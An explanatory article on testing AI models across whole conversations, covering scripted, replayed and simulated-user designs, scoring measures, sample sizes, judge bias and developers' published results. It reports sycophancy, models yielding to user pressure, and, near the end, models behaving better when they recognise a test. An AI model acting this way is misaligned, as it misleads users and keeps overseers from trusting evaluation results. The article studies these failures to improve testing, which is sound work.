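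Who rates the conversation may matter as much as how many turns the reward covers. Users who rate their own conversations often reveal a lot about themselves along the way, and the model can use this to work out what will please them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

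## How can whole conversations be tested?

A test of a conversation needs a user and earlier replies for the model to build on. The four common designs differ in where these come from.

| Design | Does the user react to the model? | Who wrote the earlier replies? | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | No | The tested model | Failures that only an adaptive user brings out |
| Replayed history | No | Usually another model | Failures that grow out of the model's own habits |
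| Simulated user | Yes | The tested model | Failures that only real people bring out |
| Real conversations | Yes | The model in use at the time | Rare failures, and how another model would have done |

In a fixed script, every model receives the same messages in the same order, which makes results easy to compare and repeat. *Beyond Single-Turn* calls such tests static, because the model's reply has no effect on what the user says next. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a scripted "yes" or "that one" no longer makes sense if the model has asked a different question. Scripts also find fewer failures as models improve. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), researchers trained a small model to write user messages that provoke failures, and it still found failures where ready-made cases from older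 benchmarks had largely stopped finding them.

A replay takes an existing conversation and asks the tested model for the next reply. This takes few resources, and the tester can pick histories that contain a rare mistake or an emergency. But the history may help the model. *CONFETTI* (2025) replays conversations to test how well models use software functions, and every earlier reply in those conversations is correct. The researchers warn that models can copy the style and the right steps from those replies, which would inflate their scores on later turns.

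Whole conversations can be tested with a simulated user, so that each of the model's replies follows from its earlier ones, but the test is only as good as the simulation. Real conversations don't need a simulation, but people choose what to discuss and when to stop, so long conversations differ from short ones in more than length. A company can randomly assign users to two versions of a model and compare the versions, though serious failures may be too rare to show up, and chat logs don't record what people did afterwards.

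### Looking safe in another model's history

Anthropic uses replays to test whether a newer model can recover from earlier bad replies. The model continues real conversations about mental health that older Claude models sometimes handled badly. Anthropic expects this to be harder than a fresh conversation because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

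However, a model may not accept inserted text as its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text in the model's name that argued for the opposite choice, and asked the model whether someone else had written any of it. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never wrongly flagged untouched text. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 also went back to its own preference in 28% of cases while still accepting the reply as its own.

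The effect was much stronger in histories where an AI had already done something seriously wrong. When asked about these histories, Opus 4.5 said the earlier messages weren't its own 88% of the time. A replay would pass a model that drops a harmful plan it recognises as someone else's, even if the model would carry on with a harmful plan it had started itself. Wang and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms in this setting, because they would have needed histories in which the tested model itself had behaved that badly.

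Some of this recognition relied on superficial clues. Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly every programming transcript, including most of its own successful ones. Testers can remove such tags and add a comparison group of transcripts that the tested model did write.

### Which measure to use

Suppose the café owner talks to a model for eight turns. A judge scores the replies 9, 9, 8, 3, 4, 8, 9 and 9 out of ten, and any score below 5 counts as a failure. The model first tells her that she needs 60 customers a day. At the fourth turn it concedes that 40 is enough, and at the sixth it goes back to 60. By then she has applied for a loan based on 40.

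| Measure | Result here | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Average turn score | 7.4 | The questions are largely separate |
| Worst turn | 3 | One bad reply can do lasting harm |
| Turn of first failure | Turn 4 | The tester wants to know how long a model holds out |
| Final outcome | The wrong loan | The user has a goal that someone can check |
| Recovery after an error | After two turns | Mistakes are repairable if caught early |
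| Change from the first-turn answer | None by turn 8 | The tester is looking for drift, not overall quality |

Averaging the turn of first failure requires a rule for conversations that never fail. Tang and colleagues record these as 25, the maximum number of turns. By this rule, GPT-5.6 Terra collapses on false facts at turn 14.7 on average, but a third of its conversations never collapsed, so a longer test would have produced a higher average.

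Conversations that end early cause a similar difficulty. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at the first turn, 30 of the other 90 users leave, and 6 of the remaining 60 conversations fail at the second turn. Counting 16 failures in 100 gives a success rate of 84%, but this treats the 30 conversations that ended early as if they had got through the second turn safely. A *survival curve* multiplies the shares of ongoing conversations that get through each turn, 90% × 90%, which gives 81%. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses such curves alongside worst-turn scores to compare safety training methods. The curves are accurate only if the people who left would have fared like those who stayed, which is doubtful if they left because the model annoyed them.

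Measuring how well a model recovers from its natural mistakes takes many conversations. If the model makes a mistake in 1% of turns, a tester needs about 450 conversations of 25 turns to collect 100 that contain at least one mistake. A tester who plants mistakes needs far fewer conversations, but the model may detect that the mistakes aren't its own.

The last measure in the table requires the model's answer to the same question without the conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) has a judge compare a model's reply in a conversation with its own reply to an equivalent single prompt. If the judge prefers the conversational reply less than half the time, the conversation has made the model worse. Comparing against another strong model's answer would mix this loss with differences in general ability. The comparison doesn't detect errors that a model makes from the start and never corrects. It also registers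 a change when a model rightly updates on new evidence, so someone still has to check whether the change was justified.

### Separating drift from length

Ding and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of content by comparing answers after real programming sessions with answers after equally long filler. To measure the effect of a user's pressure in a similar way, a tester can ask the same question under three conditions:

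1. at the first turn;
2. after a neutral conversation on another subject;
3. after an equally long conversation in which the user presses for the wrong answer.

Suppose the test question is how many customers the café needs, and the model gets it wrong in 4% of runs at the first turn, 7% after the neutral conversation and 31% after the pressured one. Length then accounts for 3 percentage points of the increase and pressure for 24. The two conversations have to match in number of turns, word count and layout, and the pressured one must not contain a good reason to change the answer. As in Ding and colleagues' study, the test question should go into a copy of the conversation, so that asking it midway doesn't affect the rest of the original.

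Leaving out the model's earlier replies is a weaker comparison. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the answers a model gives when its earlier replies stay in the conversation and when a fresh prompt omits them. The two versions also differ in length and message position, so the researchers don't attribute the effect to the content of the replies alone.

A fourth condition can separate the effect of the user's pressure from that of the model's own concessions. The tester blanks out the model's earlier replies in the pressured conversation but keeps their length, a control that Li and colleagues also used. If this lowered the café model's error rate from 31% to 20%, its own replies would account for 11 points and the user's messages for the remaining 13. The split is approximate because the user wrote her messages in response to the original replies,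 so her messages may read oddly without them.

Detecting small effects takes many runs. With 100 runs per condition, the 24-point effect of pressure has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is clear. The 3-point effect of length has a standard error of about 3 points and could easily be chance. The tester would need roughly 460 runs per condition for an effect that size to be twice its standard error.

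### Do simulated users behave like people?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The same model served all of them. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and polite ones 15% of the time, compared with 49%. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and complained less when something went wrong. The service model completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

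This bias is hard to correct because it isn't constant. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study with GPT-4o as the shop assistant, found that changing only the simulator could move the success rate from 67% to 76%. Americans succeeded 39% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had succeeded in three of five runs, and 31% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in none. Part of the gap between 0% and 31% is probably luck, because the researchers chose these tasks by their results in only five simulated runs. The error in the simulated success rates also varied between groups, averaging 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, who also got less help from the assistant.

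A cooperative simulated user makes a service model look too capable. Tests of sycophancy may have the opposite bias. SPINE did not allow its simulated user to concede, whereas a real person might accept the explanation or lose interest. Such a relentless user probably makes a model look too easy to sway.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person has had limited success. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings to the instructions for GPT-5 mini, some features of its behaviour moved closer to those of humans, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model simulating a person searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users, and better prompts did not close the gap. However, ranking search systems by the same model's relevance judgements gave much the same order as using those of official human assessors,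 so a simulator that is poor for one purpose can still be sound for another.

Training on real conversations works better. *DIAL* did this for Ash, a mental health support chatbot:

1. The researchers trained a simulator on up to 160,000 real sessions.
2. They trained a second model, a *discriminator*, to tell real sessions from simulated ones after every user message.
3. In each simulated session, they found the two messages that most gave the simulator away and generated eight alternatives for each.
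4. They trained the simulator to prefer the most convincing alternative, then repeated the process with a new discriminator.

After three rounds, people who had to pick the real session from a pair were right 55% of the time, down from 67% and close to guessing. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between mistake rates with real and simulated users rose from 0.53 before this process to 0.82 after two rounds. Untrained simulators were too compliant and brought out fewer mistakes.

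With only 14 versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94. The people picking out real sessions were team members, and the main results come from a single chatbot. A high correlation shows that the simulator ranks chatbots in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show that the simulator predicts how often each one fails.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0, a small simulator that produces 100 usable conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still sounds much less natural than real users. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest using simulators to compare models broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

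### Can the judge see the problem?

Three hundred conversations of 25 turns contain 7,500 replies, so a language model usually does the judging. It agrees with people less often when the options are similar in quality. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a judge model scored how faithfully simulated users imitated real ones. A human rater agreed with its choice between two simulations 80.5% of the time when the judge's scores differed by one point, and 97.4% when they differed by at least three. High agreement on obvious cases is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be reliable in a test where models differ slightly.

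Model judges can also be systematically biased. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 gave the service model much higher ratings for human-likeness than the people who had dealt with it did, but was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task. An automatic check of the final database could not replace human ratings either. People considered 71% of the conversations that failed this check successful, perhaps often because the assistant had solved the problem another way or had correctly refused a request.

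A judge can only find problems that are detectable from the part of the conversation it is given. The SPINE judge was given only the latest exchange, the false claim and the correct answer. That is enough to tell whether a reply endorses the claim, and it makes it easy to record the turn where the failure happens. But a judge like this would approve all four answers that together let the manager identify an anonymous complainant, because each is harmless by itself.

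The judge in FIGS reads the complete conversation and first gives one score for severity. In a separate pass, it lists the rules that the model broke, but it cannot change the score. This stops a long list of minor faults from adding up to a severe verdict. However, the earlier replies could influence a judge that reads everything, as they influence the model. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* checked for this by repeating its comparisons with a judge that saw only the user's earlier messages.

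### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of conversations contain a serious failure. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that *n* independent conversations would all pass is 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% when

*n* > ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

so the developer needs 299 conversations without a single failure. A handy approximation for the upper limit after a perfect record is 3/*n*. If one conversation fails, the developer needs 473 to support the same claim, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 perfect ones.

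Published tests are often smaller. GPT-5.6 Terra had no failures in the first five turns of 100 stereotype conversations, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Anthropic reports a 60% pass rate on self-harm conversations with a margin of error of 14 points, which suggests a set of about 50 conversations. Even if all 50 had passed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%.

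The sample size is the number of conversations, not turns, because turns within a conversation influence each other. Repeated runs of the same scenario may also add less information than new scenarios would. If a developer runs 30 scenarios ten times each and every scenario always turns out the same way, the 300 conversations contain no more information than 30. Seeing no failures would then show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most 9.5%. This limit applies only to the kind of conversation sampled, so a test of ten-turn conversations can't rule out failures at turn 40.

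If the judge misses a fifth of failures, an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate becomes 1.25%. If it also wrongly flags 3% of sound conversations, it will flag about nine out of 300 even when none of them failed, and a person will have to read those nine.

### What developers test and what they leave out

In late 2025, Anthropic published results on suicide and self-harm from tests with single messages, multi-turn conversations and replays. The tests left out the standing instructions that Claude has on claude.ai. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses, and its first column covers single messages with a clear risk.

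| Model | Single message | Conversation | Continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The models score about the same on single messages but clearly differ on the other two tests. Opus 4.5 did better at continuing an older model's conversations than in the ordinary multi-turn test, although Anthropic considers continuing the harder task. This may be because the two tests use different conversations. But Opus 4.5 also often disowned bad histories in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so it might have found it easier to change course after another model's mistakes than after its own.

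A simulated user and a replay gave nearly opposite impressions of how well Claude models handle sycophancy. In Anthropic's *automated behavioural audit*, one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges, another model grades the transcript, and people check a sample of the grades. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. In the replay, the models continued older conversations that might already have become sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes these low figures to a trade-off with warmth. It had not selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. The results suggest that a model that usually avoids sycophancy may still fail to correct it in a conversation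 already under way.

Anthropic has released Petri, a version of the audit that outsiders can run on any model. The auditor adapts to each model's replies, so two models can end up in quite different conversations, and a difference in their scores partly reflects what the auditor did.

In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets for mental health and for emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for that August's versions, describes newer tests in which a simulated user adapts to the model over an extended conversation and a grader checks every reply instead of only the last. In the adaptive self-harm test, the share of replies that complied with policy fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score on the standard self-harm test, which grades only the final reply, barely changed,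 from 93.7% to 93.4%. The adaptive test's emotional reliance score fell from 98.9% to 96.1%, but OpenAI treats those two results as broadly comparable.

A developer relying on the standard test would have missed the drop in self-harm results. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users, and it was still investigating the discrepancy at release. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so they may have exposed a weakness that ordinary users rarely trigger. The live trial may also have been too small to detect a rise in such rare replies.

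OpenAI's figures are hard to translate into risk per conversation because they give the share of acceptable replies, and the company doesn't state how long the conversations were. If each contained ten replies, a 90.1% pass rate could mean that anywhere from 1% to 90% of conversations were free of violations, depending on whether the bad replies were spread across almost every conversation or concentrated in a tenth of them. Failure rates for each turn would be more useful, but neither this system card nor Anthropic's post gives them.

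Outside tests tend to be short. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) examines how models affect people's wellbeing, with Claude Sonnet 5 playing the user. It runs each scenario once per model, for at most six turns. The team chose Sonnet 5 after five of its own experts rated several simulators for realism, which is a weaker check than comparing the simulators with real users. Six turns can reveal a reply that invites dependence, but the test can't show whether someone would come to depend on a chatbot over several months, because the simulated user starts afresh each time.

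Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists this among the limits of its alignment results and warns that seeing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. More realistic simulated users could reduce this problem, since polite, complete, 40-word messages are a clue that no person is typing.
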